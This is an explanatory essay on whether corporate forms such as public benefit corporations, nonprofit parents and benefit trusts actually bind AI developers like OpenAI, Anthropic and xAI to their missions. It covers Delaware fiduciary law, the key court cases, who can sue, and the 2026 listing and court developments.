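# Corporate forms for mission-driven AI developers and whether they constrain conduct

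## Whom a company's directors must serve, and who can sue them

Several leading developers of artificial intelligence have changed their corporate governance, the rules that determine who controls a company and for whose benefit. They say the changes protect a public mission from the pressure to make a profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a charity as its parent. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a trust that elects directors. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the business affects. A corporate form can allow directors to do many things without obliging them to do any of them, and whether it has changed what they do is a separate question.

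Each of these devices departs in some way from ordinary company law, so the ordinary law comes first. Most of what follows is the law of Delaware, the US state where OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are incorporated.

### Who controls a company

A company is a legal person, separate from its shareholders. Its founders create it by filing a certificate of incorporation, usually called the charter, which sets its purpose, share classes and voting rules. Shareholders (Delaware lawyers say stockholders) elect the directors. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and other officers, who run the business day to day.

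Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and shareholders cannot give it orders. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few major transactions, and holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove a director without giving a reason. A shareholder who dislikes a policy must therefore persuade the directors, get them replaced or sue them.

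Much of this is only a default. The charter can let the holders of one class of shares elect one or more directors, and it can give some directors more votes than others. Where a class elects its own director, only that class can vote to remove the director without cause. A single share with no economic value can therefore let its holder elect a director whom the other shareholders cannot remove without cause. Anthropic's trust holds its power through a share of this kind.

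### Duty, deference and standing

Because directors control other people's money, they owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty to the company and those it is run for. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language account of its company law, identifies those people as the stockholders. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the best interests of the company and keeping one's own interests out of the decision. It also requires directors not to break the law to make money, and to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for complying with the regulations that apply to it. Care means making decisions on adequate information. Delaware judges apply this standard leniently, normally stepping in only for gross negligence, and a charter can free directors from paying damages for careless decisions but not from liability for disloyal ones.

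Courts are more lenient still under the business judgment rule, by which they don't second-guess directors who decide in good faith, informed and without a conflict of interest. William Chandler, then the head of Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, explained how the rule works in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* (Chandler, 2010), a dispute over the classified-advertising site Craigslist. A judge starts by presuming that the directors were informed and honestly believed they were acting in the company's interest. The decision then stands if any rational business purpose can explain it, even if it turned out badly. To overcome the presumption, the person suing must bring evidence, for instance that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, lacked the relevant information or acted in bad faith.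 If they succeed, the directors must prove that the decision was entirely fair. Many company lawsuits are disputes over which of these tests applies.

Section 144 of the Delaware Code protects most transactions between a company and its controlling shareholder from fiduciary claims if a committee of disinterested directors approves the deal in good faith and on full information. Approval by an informed and uncoerced vote of the disinterested shareholders has the same effect, as does proof that the deal was fair.

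None of this helps anyone who cannot get into court. Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim, and in an ordinary company it is shareholders who have it for breaches of directors' duties. If the directors have harmed the company itself, say by wasting its money, a shareholder can sue on the company's behalf. This is a derivative suit. The shareholder must first ask the board to bring the case or show that asking would be futile, and any damages go to the company. If the harm fell on the shareholder directly, the shareholder sues in person. Employees, customers and the general public have no such claim. They have whatever their contracts, the law of accidental injury and the regulators give them. (Charities have no shareholders at all, and there a state attorney general takes the place of the private plaintiff.)

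### Shareholder primacy and its critics

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors must run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Stakeholder theory holds that they should also serve employees, customers, creditors and the wider public for their own sake. Zingales, in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, dates the disagreement at least to the early 1930s, when two law professors, Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd, debated it in the *Harvard Law Review*.

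Berle argued that managers hold all their powers in trust for shareholders. Dodd answered that the public had come to see large companies as having a social function as well as a profit-making one, and that the law would follow. Berle's reply, probably the most useful part of the exchange, was that if managers are released from their duty to shareholders before anyone has worked out a clear and enforceable duty to somebody else, they will answer to nobody. He did not claim that shareholders deserved to come first.

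The economist Milton Friedman argued in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) that an executive is the agent of the people who own the business. In his view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interest requires is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or workers. The executive is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to use the proceeds, without being elected or having any particular expertise in the social problem he has chosen.

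Friedman's essay permits more than people who cite it often acknowledge. He did not object to a sole owner giving up his own profit. He allowed that a group might set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital, whose manager would then rightly serve that purpose. He regarded spending on a local community that pays off in recruitment or goodwill as self-interest under a flattering name. His objection therefore applies mainly when managers, or some of the shareholders, impose a mission on the other shareholders after they have invested, and it has little force against a company whose investors all knew when they bought in that the mission might cost them money.

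In *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), the legal scholar Lynn Stout challenged the doctrine on legal and economic grounds. She pointed out that the business judgment rule leaves directors with no enforceable duty to maximize anything. The Delaware Code's *§ 101. Incorporators; how corporation formed; purposes* also lets people form a corporation for any lawful business or purpose. Her economic argument was that "the shareholder" whose wealth directors are meant to maximize does not exist, because real shareholders differ in how long they hold their shares, what else they own and what they are willing to let a company do on their behalf. A pension fund with a stake in every large company, for example, gains nothing when one of them profits by damaging the others. With Margaret Blair, Stout had also argued that employees and suppliers commit themselves to a firm in ways that no contract can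 fully protect, and that they do so more readily when the board does not answer to any single group.

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita replied to this school in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). They conceded that companies do real harm to outsiders, but argued that directors will not do much about it, because shareholders elect them and their pay usually moves with the share price, while stakeholders can neither vote nor sue. For evidence, they examined the 2019 statement in which the chief executives of large American companies promised to serve all stakeholders. Nearly all of the companies that replied to their questions said the board had not approved signing it. They also feared that such promises would reduce the pressure on legislatures to regulate. Their evidence concerns voluntary statements by conventional companies, so it does not settle what happens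 when someone other than the shareholders appoints the directors. Their argument does imply, much as Berle's did, that new wording in a charter is not enough by itself to make directors serve stakeholders.

### What the courts have required

Advocates of shareholder primacy most often quote a sentence from a Michigan court case about the Ford Motor Company. In the year ending in the summer of 1916, the company made almost $60 million, and it held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford, who owned 58 per cent of the shares, stopped the special dividends and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although he could sell every car at the old price. He also planned a large expansion that included a smelting plant. He said he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of the industrial system. John and Horace Dodge, who held a tenth of the shares, sued.

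In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors could choose how to pursue that profit but could not replace it with another purpose. They could build a hospital for employees, but could not adopt "a general purpose and plan to benefit mankind at the expense of others". The court upheld an order to pay a dividend of $19,275,385.96.

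Apart from the dividend, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for Ford. It lifted the trial court's orders barring the smelter and freezing the company's fixed assets, remarking that judges "are not business experts". The court hardly needed the famous sentence to order the dividend. The company would have had almost $30 million left even if it had paid for the whole expansion at once, and courts already had a rule against directors who arbitrarily withhold a surplus. Rhee (2023) therefore calls the sentence gratuitous, and Financial History (2022) denies that the decision made profit maximization the guide for directors. Roe (2021) adds a reason why Ford defended himself so badly. He had a very profitable monopoly, needed cash for the River Rouge factory, and had raised wages to keep unions out and workers motivated, but pleading these commercial motives openly would have damaged the brand with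 his workers and customers.

Some ninety years later, a Delaware judge heard a similar defence in the Craigslist case. eBay had bought 28.4 per cent of the company in 2004. The other two shareholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, ran the site largely as a community service, with nearly all advertisements free. When eBay launched a competing site in 2007, they adopted a rights plan (a "poison pill") that stopped eBay from buying more shares and from selling its stake as one block. They also issued shares in a way that diluted eBay to 24.9 per cent, and staggered the board elections so that eBay was no longer guaranteed a seat. They defended the pill as a way to preserve Craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

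Chandler struck down the pill and the share issue. Because a pill is a defensive measure, the directors had to show a proper corporate purpose and a reasonable response, and he found that they had acted to punish eBay. Although that was enough to strike down the pill, he also held that directors of a for-profit company cannot use a pill to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization". The directors had accepted millions of dollars from eBay, and he reasoned that running a for-profit corporation obliged them at least to promote its value for stockholders.

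The court upheld the staggered board under the business judgment rule. It also left the free advertisements in place, and eBay had not asked it to end them. Chandler outlined a commercial argument for them that the defendants had not seriously tried to prove, which was that free listings attract the people employers and estate agents pay to reach. He also noted that if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders affected, there would have been no one to object.

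The law is strictest when a company is being sold. In 1985 the cosmetics maker Revlon was fighting a hostile bid from Pantry Pride, which had risen from the mid-$40s a share to $56.25. Revlon's board agreed to deal exclusively with a friendlier buyer, Forstmann Little, at $57.25 a share. The board favored Forstmann partly because it would support the price of notes Revlon had issued, whose holders were threatening to sue the directors.

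Delaware's Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the arrangement. Moore (1986) wrote in *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* that once the break-up of the company was inevitable, the directors became "auctioneers" whose one job was to get the best price for shareholders. Before that point, a board may consider other groups if doing so brings shareholders some rationally related benefit, but during an auction it may not. The noteholders were owed only what their contract gave them. The duty is still law, and Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022), a law firm's guide updated in June 2026, describes it as applying to changes of control generally. Selling minority stakes to raise money does not trigger it, because control does not change.

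Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter shows this effect. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press, in an article carried by Boston 25 News, that Musk's offer was far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers, so the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate.

### How far an ordinary board can go on safety

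Unless the company is being sold, an ordinary board has wide discretion. Suppose the directors of a conventional AI company delay a profitable model for three months of testing. They can cite the risk of lawsuits or regulation, the trust of corporate customers, or the difficulty of hiring researchers who think the firm reckless, and any of these is a rational business purpose. If the directors are informed, honest and free of conflicts, a shareholder who sues over the lost revenue will almost certainly fail, and the amount lost makes little difference.

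Directors have less discretion when they say that they are giving up shareholders' money for humanity's sake and expect no return, as the Craigslist defendants more or less did. This limit depends partly on drafting, since a board with competent lawyers will record a business reason. Directors have no such discretion in a sale of control, where they cannot accept a lower bid on the grounds that the bidder would handle dangerous models more carefully. The limit on sales may matter more for an AI developer, because a new owner can undo every earlier safety decision.

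The same deference to business judgment protects a board that releases the model at once and halves its testing budget. So long as the board breaks no law, nobody outside the company can sue for breach of duty. Shareholders who want faster growth can also vote out a cautious board. Ordinary company law therefore mostly permits spending on safety but very rarely requires it.

A device that is supposed to do more than that has to answer four questions:

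- What duty does it create?
- To whom do the directors owe it?
- Who can enforce it?
- Who can remove it?

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders, and shareholders enforce them. The charter can exempt directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, but not the duty of loyalty. The board and a majority of the voting shares can together change most of the other rules. A mission clause can fail because of what duty it creates, who is owed that duty, who can enforce it, or how it can be removed. If directors owe a duty to the public but only shareholders can sue over it, enforcement depends on a shareholder who is willing to have the company earn less. If the board and shareholders can repeal the clause by ordinary vote, it will last only until it becomes expensive to them.

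## The legal forms of the leading AI developers and why they chose them

Among the leading AI developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly given a body that exists to serve a mission the power to choose most of their directors. At most of the others, a founder or the ordinary shareholders choose the board, and the directors have no known enforceable duty to a mission.

OpenAI adopted its current form in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced that the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation (PBC) called OpenAI Group. Both share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity.

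Anthropic called itself "Anthropic, PBC" when it announced the confidential draft of its registration statement, which a US company files before selling shares to the public. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors, and holders of the founders' special share and the ordinary shares together elect the other three, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on a copy of the filing.

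xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the Grok models, has belonged to his rocket company SpaceX since 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Texas corporation in which Musk can decide the election of every director for as long as he holds a majority of the votes. He held 85.1 per cent of them before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Microsoft is a Washington state corporation, according to Musk and Zilis (2024), in *Verified First Amended Complaint*, part of a lawsuit that Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft.

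In the table, "mission power" means a power to direct or block the company for the mission's sake. Rows marked with an asterisk give the structure as generally understood, which no company filing confirms in full.

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who holds the mission power | Who can enforce it | Listed or private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit parent | The OpenAI Foundation | The OpenAI Foundation | Attorneys general of California and Delaware; large shareholders, including the Foundation | Private |
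| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four seats); founders and ordinary shareholders (three seats) | The trust, alongside the founders | Large shareholders | Listed, November 2026 |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Part of a Texas corporation | Elon Musk | None known | No mission duty known | Listed, June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, within Alphabet* | Part of a Delaware corporation | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes | None known | No mission duty known | Listed |
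| Meta* | Delaware corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through ten-vote shares | None known | No mission duty known | Listed |
| Microsoft* | Washington corporation | Shareholders, one vote per share | None known | No mission duty known | Listed |
| Mistral* | French simplified joint-stock company | Undisclosed | None known | No mission duty known | Private |
| Safe Superintelligence* | US corporation | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Private |
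| Thinking Machines Lab* | PBC (reported) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Large shareholders, if it is a Delaware PBC | Private |
| DeepSeek* | Chinese limited company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, as controlling owner | None known | No mission duty known | Private |
| Alibaba* | Cayman Islands company | Shareholders; a partnership of senior managers can nominate a majority | None known | No mission duty known | Listed |

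OpenAI and Anthropic started as AI laboratories with no other business. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba already had public shareholders when they began developing AI, and those shareholders had invested in ordinary companies. A company can adopt a mission-bound form much more easily at the start, when the founders own nearly everything and later investors can accept the terms or choose not to invest.

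### Why founders adopt mission-bound forms

Founders give several reasons for tying a company to a mission, but sceptics usually point to one of two others. Some see it as signalling, because the form earns goodwill and requires so little that a developer with no real commitment would adopt it too. Others see it as entrenchment, because the mission gives founders a respectable reason for making themselves hard to remove.

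One motive for these structures is legal protection from investors. In its filing, Anthropic describes its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price, The Straits Times reported. Investors who buy shares after that warning will find it hard to complain when the company passes up revenue.

A sceptic can reply that the board of an ordinary corporation hardly needs benefit status to delay a model, because the business judgment rule would already defeat nearly any suit over the delay. Benefit status should therefore matter mainly when someone wants to buy the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the founders' share of the vote on general shareholder matters at 50.1 per cent, which would probably also be enough to block an unwelcome buyer, whatever Anthropic's charter said about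 public benefit.

The ways the founders can lose their special votes suggest that those votes entrench the founders rather than protect the mission. Under the terms The Straits Times described, a co-founder can lose membership of the Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". The special votes begin to expire once two or fewer co-founders or their successors remain. None of these conditions concerns how well the company has served its mission, except possibly "cause", depending on how it is defined.

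If Anthropic's founders had cared only about keeping control, they would not have let a trust elect most of the board. They could have copied SpaceX, where Musk has no such trust to deal with. How much control they gave up is disputed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely.

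Another motive, dating back to OpenAI's beginnings, is fear that a single person or company will control the technology. Musk and Zilis allege that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, pitched the nonprofit to Musk as a counterweight to Google's DeepMind that would spread its technology by making it open source. Both were suing Altman when they gave this account, and Musk owned a competitor by then. Anthropic applies the same idea by dividing its founders' power among seven people with one vote each, whereas SpaceX leaves that power with one person.

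The seven co-founders may not vote independently. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings, some of the group have known each other for more than a decade, and all seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020. A vote in which the others overruled Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would be good evidence that power is really divided, as would the trust's election of a director whom the founders opposed.

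OpenAI also had a practical reason to begin as a charity, which it did in Delaware on 8 December 2015. US charities can receive tax-deductible donations, and Musk and Zilis say that Musk gave tens of millions of dollars in seed money. According to PBS, Musk had discussed in emails before the founding whether a standard for-profit company would be better, and OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him about those emails when Musk's suit came to trial in 2026.

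The sceptical view is that charity status suited OpenAI while research was cheap and donors could pay for it. The dates fit that view fairly well. Musk and Zilis trace the partnership that became OpenAI's commercial arm, then called SummerSafe, to 19 September 2018, less than three years after the charity's founding. Taylor dates the for-profit business to 2019. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Musk testified that he had found the investments of 2019 and 2021 unproblematic because the investors' returns were capped, though he added that a high enough cap would be no limit.

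The founders' choices after donations stopped mattering should therefore be more informative than their original choice. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control, although Altman told reporters that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company" (Fortune, 2025). Accepting that disadvantage is some evidence of sincerity. However, he was speaking under pressure. Former employees and other charities had petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring, and Taylor acknowledges that OpenAI made several changes after nearly a year of talks with those two offices. The decision to keep nonprofit control is thus poor evidence of what OpenAI's leaders would have chosen without that pressure.

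The same episode bears on credibility with regulators. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that OpenAI's governance safeguards were important to its mission. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the restructuring, asked the attorneys general to find out why those safeguards had become obstacles to the mission a year later. This is roughly what one would expect of a signal that a company can easily send when legislators are listening and withdraws when it becomes a burden. The fit is imperfect, because the nonprofit kept control even though the cap on investors' returns was removed. Taylor still claims that OpenAI has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". A regulator weighing that claim would do better to ask which safeguards OpenAI has kept when they worked against its own interests. For customers, the equivalent evidence would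 be contracts that a developer won or lost because of its governance.

Outsiders can test the recruitment motive more easily, since staff can leave. According to Musk and Zilis, part of Altman's pitch in 2015 was that a nonprofit would attract world-class scientists. Anthropic's filing lists among its core advantages a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", but a company of any legal form could claim such a culture. A sceptic would say that researchers go where the pay is. Shares are a large part of that pay. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed against a former employee, describes one of the company's first 20 or so engineers selling about $7 million of stock in the summer of 2025 before resigning to join OpenAI.

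If staff care about the legal form, some should accept lower pay to work under it, and more should leave when the company weakens it. The petition by former OpenAI employees shows that at least some of them cared about the form itself, but not how many others would have turned down a job over it.

Low-cost signalling is most plausible when a company chooses its legal form for general reputation, because almost any company would like to be thought responsible. It therefore matters how much the form costs its founders. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. If they did, the shares still sold for $83, above the initial range of $70 to $78, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. They opened at $111.50 before falling back to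 about $99.

Nobody knows what the same business would have been worth as an ordinary corporation, and strong demand for AI shares could have hidden a real discount. But if benefit status costs as little as those prices suggest, adopting it is very weak evidence of a company's intentions. The founders' promise to give 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares to charitable causes would be a more expensive signal. Their combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so keeping the promise would mean giving away about $120 billion. However, the promise concerns only their wealth, so a founder could keep it in full while running the company for profit.

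Giving up revenue for the mission would be even better evidence. Anthropic's filing says that it chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could direct its computing power to research and safety priorities. But a company short of computing power has commercial reasons to concentrate on what it does best. thezvi, who is sympathetic to the mission, complains that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and presents it as a normal company. Some of the filing may have been worded for investors, but this leaves outsiders with fewer commitments to hold the company to.

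### xAI's benefit status

xAI took on benefit status within a year of its founding and later stopped claiming it. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's online business register, records that the state received ordinary for-profit articles for X.AI Corp. on 9 March 2023. The change came about eight months later. Peterson, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, reported for the technology news site The Information that a filing from late November had organized xAI as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC.

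xAI's stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", which is far vaguer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's mission and does not mention AI. According to The Decoder, Nevada's rules would require xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance with that purpose every year and to publish a report on its public impact.

In a sworn court complaint dated 14 November 2024, Musk, Zilis and xAI described xAI as a public benefit corporation formed under Nevada law. They said it was suing partly to keep AI development safe and responsible, for the benefit of stakeholders and "society at large". On 5 May 2025, Fortune still listed xAI, with Anthropic, among the AI companies that had chosen this form.

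By 28 August 2025, xAI had changed the description, calling X.AI Corp. simply "a Nevada corporation" in the suit against its former engineer. The two complaints do not establish when the benefit corporation status ended. It may have ended before the first complaint, because a party's lawyers can repeat an out-of-date description, or it may still have been in place at the second, because a benefit corporation is also a corporation. Only the state's register could settle the date. Musk's testimony in 2026 that xAI was a for-profit business doesn't help either, because benefit corporations are for-profit companies.

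xAI had reportedly dropped the status by the time of the second complaint. If it did, there was no public argument like the one over OpenAI's restructuring. Two attorneys general were bound to protect the assets of OpenAI's charity, and OpenAI's plans drew petitions, open letters and lawsuits. xAI had no charity and no trust, and nobody outside the company is known to have had a right to object. SpaceX accounts for its merger with xAI as a transaction between companies under common control, so Musk controlled the votes needed to change xAI's form at least by the time of the merger.

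## Public benefit corporations: the statute and how such firms have fared

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law, and xAI adopted Nevada's version of the form. Delaware created the PBC in 2013, and the rules for it are in just eight sections, 361 to 368, of the state's General Corporation Law. A PBC follows ordinary company law on anything those sections don't cover, such as how shareholders elect directors.

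### What the directors must do

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit that the company will promote and state in its heading that the company is a PBC. The benefit can be almost any positive effect, or reduction in a negative one, on any group of people, communities or interests other than the shareholders as such. The statute does not require any official to approve the choice.

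Some companies name a benefit narrow enough for an outsider to check. The eyewear maker Warby Parker promises access to products and services that promote vision and eye health, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a Reuters explainer. Anthropic's charter of 7 May 2026 commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". A board could cite those words to justify releasing a powerful model early, on the grounds that a careful company ought to lead the field, or to justify holding the model back.

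Section 365 contains the duty to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company materially affects, and the named public benefit. The duty is mandatory, but the statute does not rank the three interests or set a minimum that any of them must receive. Anthropic's filing warns investors that its board may not resolve conflicts in their favour, CNA reported. The board could also resolve every conflict in their favour, as long as it had weighed the other two interests each time. (OpenAI's charter is stricter on safety and security matters, where the board must consider only the mission.)

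In the earlier example, a PBC's board could comply with the statute either by delaying the profitable model for three months of testing or by releasing it at once. Directors who delay can cite the mission and don't need a commercial reason. Directors who release the model can record that they considered the risks and thought the benefits to customers and investors outweighed them.

Section 365 also makes either decision hard to challenge. It treats directors as having met their fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders if the decision was informed and disinterested and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is close to the business judgment rule, except that directors no longer have to connect the decision to shareholder value.

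Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would in an ordinary company. A founder with billions of dollars in stock can therefore vote on how to weigh profit against safety and still count as disinterested. Where there is no conflict, a court deciding whether directors must pay damages does not treat a failure to balance these interests as bad faith or disloyalty. Most large companies' charters already excuse directors from damages for carelessness, so shareholders who proved that a board had never balanced these interests would usually collect nothing from its members.

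A charter can remove this protection from damages. Gibson Dunn's client note *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) advises PBCs to check whether theirs does. A developer could use one sentence in its charter to make its directors take some personal risk over the mission, so any AI company's charter is worth checking for such a sentence.

Section 366 requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years. The report must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of how well the company has done. The company does not have to publish the report or have it audited, though its charter or bylaws can require both.

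This kind of self-assessment suits a company with an honest board and a measurable goal. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. Gadinis is more hopeful about listed companies. He expects investors to ask Anthropic many questions now that its shares trade publicly, and the company to answer partly because it wants their trust.

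Evidence on how well companies comply is old and comes mostly from small firms. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for the reports that state law required 100 benefit corporations to publish, and found them for fewer than one in ten. His study would be hard to repeat in Delaware, where a company doesn't have to send its report to anyone but its shareholders.

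### Who can sue, and how many shares it takes

Nobody outside the company can enforce the balancing duty. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Outsiders and employees without shares are therefore no better placed than in an ordinary company, and even a charity devoted to the benefit named in the charter cannot sue to enforce the duty.

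The practical case for this is that if a company's stated benefit is to humanity, every living person is a beneficiary, and a board that had to answer to all of them in court could hardly make a decision. But it also means the public is owed a duty it cannot enforce, the kind Berle warned about in the 1930s.

That leaves the shareholders, who can sue over balancing only if they meet the ownership threshold in section 367. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the outstanding shares on the day they file. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need the lesser of 2 per cent or shares with a market value of $2 million. The threshold applies only to balancing suits, so a shareholder with a single share can still sue over an ordinary breach of loyalty, such as a director's self-dealing.

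For a company of Anthropic's size, listing makes an enormous difference. At the offer price of $83, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026) quotes from the company's press release, a $2 million holding is

$$\frac{\$2{,}000{,}000}{\$83} \approx 24{,}100 \text{ shares.}$$

The value of 2 per cent of the company depends on how many shares exist. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a blog post, estimates that about 13.2 billion were outstanding after the offering, leaving out employee options and other shares not yet issued. On that estimate, 2 per cent is

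$$0.02 \times 13.2 \text{ billion} = 264 \text{ million shares},$$

worth about $21.9 billion at the offer price. The listed-company threshold is nearly 11,000 times smaller.

The estimate could be far off without changing the conclusion, because 2 per cent of the shares is the lower threshold only when the whole company is worth less than $100 million. Before the listing, Anthropic's shareholders could not use the $2 million threshold. Freedom Bunker notes that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, so a balancing suit then would have required about $19.3 billion of stock. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders need the full 2 per cent.

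The statute uses the market value on the day of filing, so the number of shares required falls as the price rises. At $99, roughly where Anthropic's shares settled on their first day, the requirement is about 20,200 shares.

Many early employees probably hold that much, as do many pension funds and wealthy individuals. A group of staff who believed the company had abandoned its mission could now sue, which was practically impossible a few months earlier. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, according to Boston 25 News. A fund with that stake would meet even the private-company threshold, although whether it would ever sue its own donor depends on who runs it.

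However, the shareholders' financial interests are one of the three things the board has to balance, so a hedge fund with $2 million of stock can use the same section to argue that the directors gave too much weight to safety and too little to returns. It could cite Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and its commitment to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, both reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

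Profit-minded shareholders also have more reason to pay for a lawsuit than those defending the mission, because winning might raise the value of their shares, while a ruling for the mission might lower it. An advocacy group normally cannot buy shares and then sue on the company's behalf over a past decision, because the plaintiff must have owned stock when the directors made it.

### The first court ruling

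No court is known to have decided whether a PBC's directors balanced the three interests properly. Until July 2026 there was no direct case law on PBCs, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco. The closest a court has come to deciding the question is the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026).

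The company in that case, MPower, is a PBC that lends money to international students at American universities. It needed $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025 to satisfy its lenders. Two of those lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5 per cent of its stock. They offered $20 million in new money if they could convert the old debt into shares at a very low price. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last funding round, in 2021. Conversion would give the two funds nearly 85 per cent of the company.

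MPower's board handed the decision on the financing to a committee of three independent directors, which hired its own lawyers and financial adviser and looked for a deal that would dilute the other shareholders less. Holders of more than half the stock objected in writing and asked for a shareholder vote, which the company's lawyer and chief executive had also recommended. The committee approved the financing without a vote, and shareholders with nearly 30 per cent of the stock sued.

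Cook dismissed the suit without deciding whether the committee had done the required balancing. The plaintiffs had conceded that the three directors were independent and that there was no evidence of gross negligence. In their complaint, they challenged only the search for a better offer, which concerned the shareholders' own money, and did not claim that the directors had failed to inform themselves about students or anyone else the company affected. They waited until a later brief to argue that no balancing had taken place, which was too late, and they had no facts to support the argument. Cook pointed out that they had not used their right to inspect the company's records before suing.

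He also read the last part of the statutory test, about what a person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve, as a bar on waste. A company would fail it only if it got literally nothing for what it gave. MPower had received the money it urgently needed. A developer that halved its safety testing to release a product sooner would also pass easily, because it would get revenue earlier.

More importantly, Cook rejected the plaintiffs' reliance on the *Revlon* duty to get shareholders the best price in a sale of control. He held that PBC directors have no such duty, because section 365 requires them to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. He left open whether courts should still examine a PBC sale more closely than an everyday business decision, perhaps by asking whether the directors struck a reasonable balance, but said these plaintiffs would almost certainly have lost under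 that test too.

The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), unlike those of an ordinary corporation, can accept a lower bid from a buyer who would handle dangerous models more carefully. This is probably the largest legal difference that PBC status makes, but the law does not require them to choose that buyer. They could sell to a reckless buyer at a higher price, provided they were informed and disinterested and had weighed the public benefit.

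The statute also gives some protection to the buyer, which shareholders sometimes sue for helping directors breach their duties. If the statute treats the directors as having met those duties, the buyer cannot have helped breach them, and Cook dismissed the claim against the two funds for that reason.

Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the case because the plaintiffs conceded so much, and notes that a higher court may disagree. A complaint that used board minutes to show that the directors never discussed the public benefit would be harder to dismiss. Boards can anticipate such a complaint, and the firm recommends that they record how the directors weighed all three interests at the time of each decision. Keeping this record might make some boards think harder about the mission, but it will also protect boards that keep it only on legal advice.

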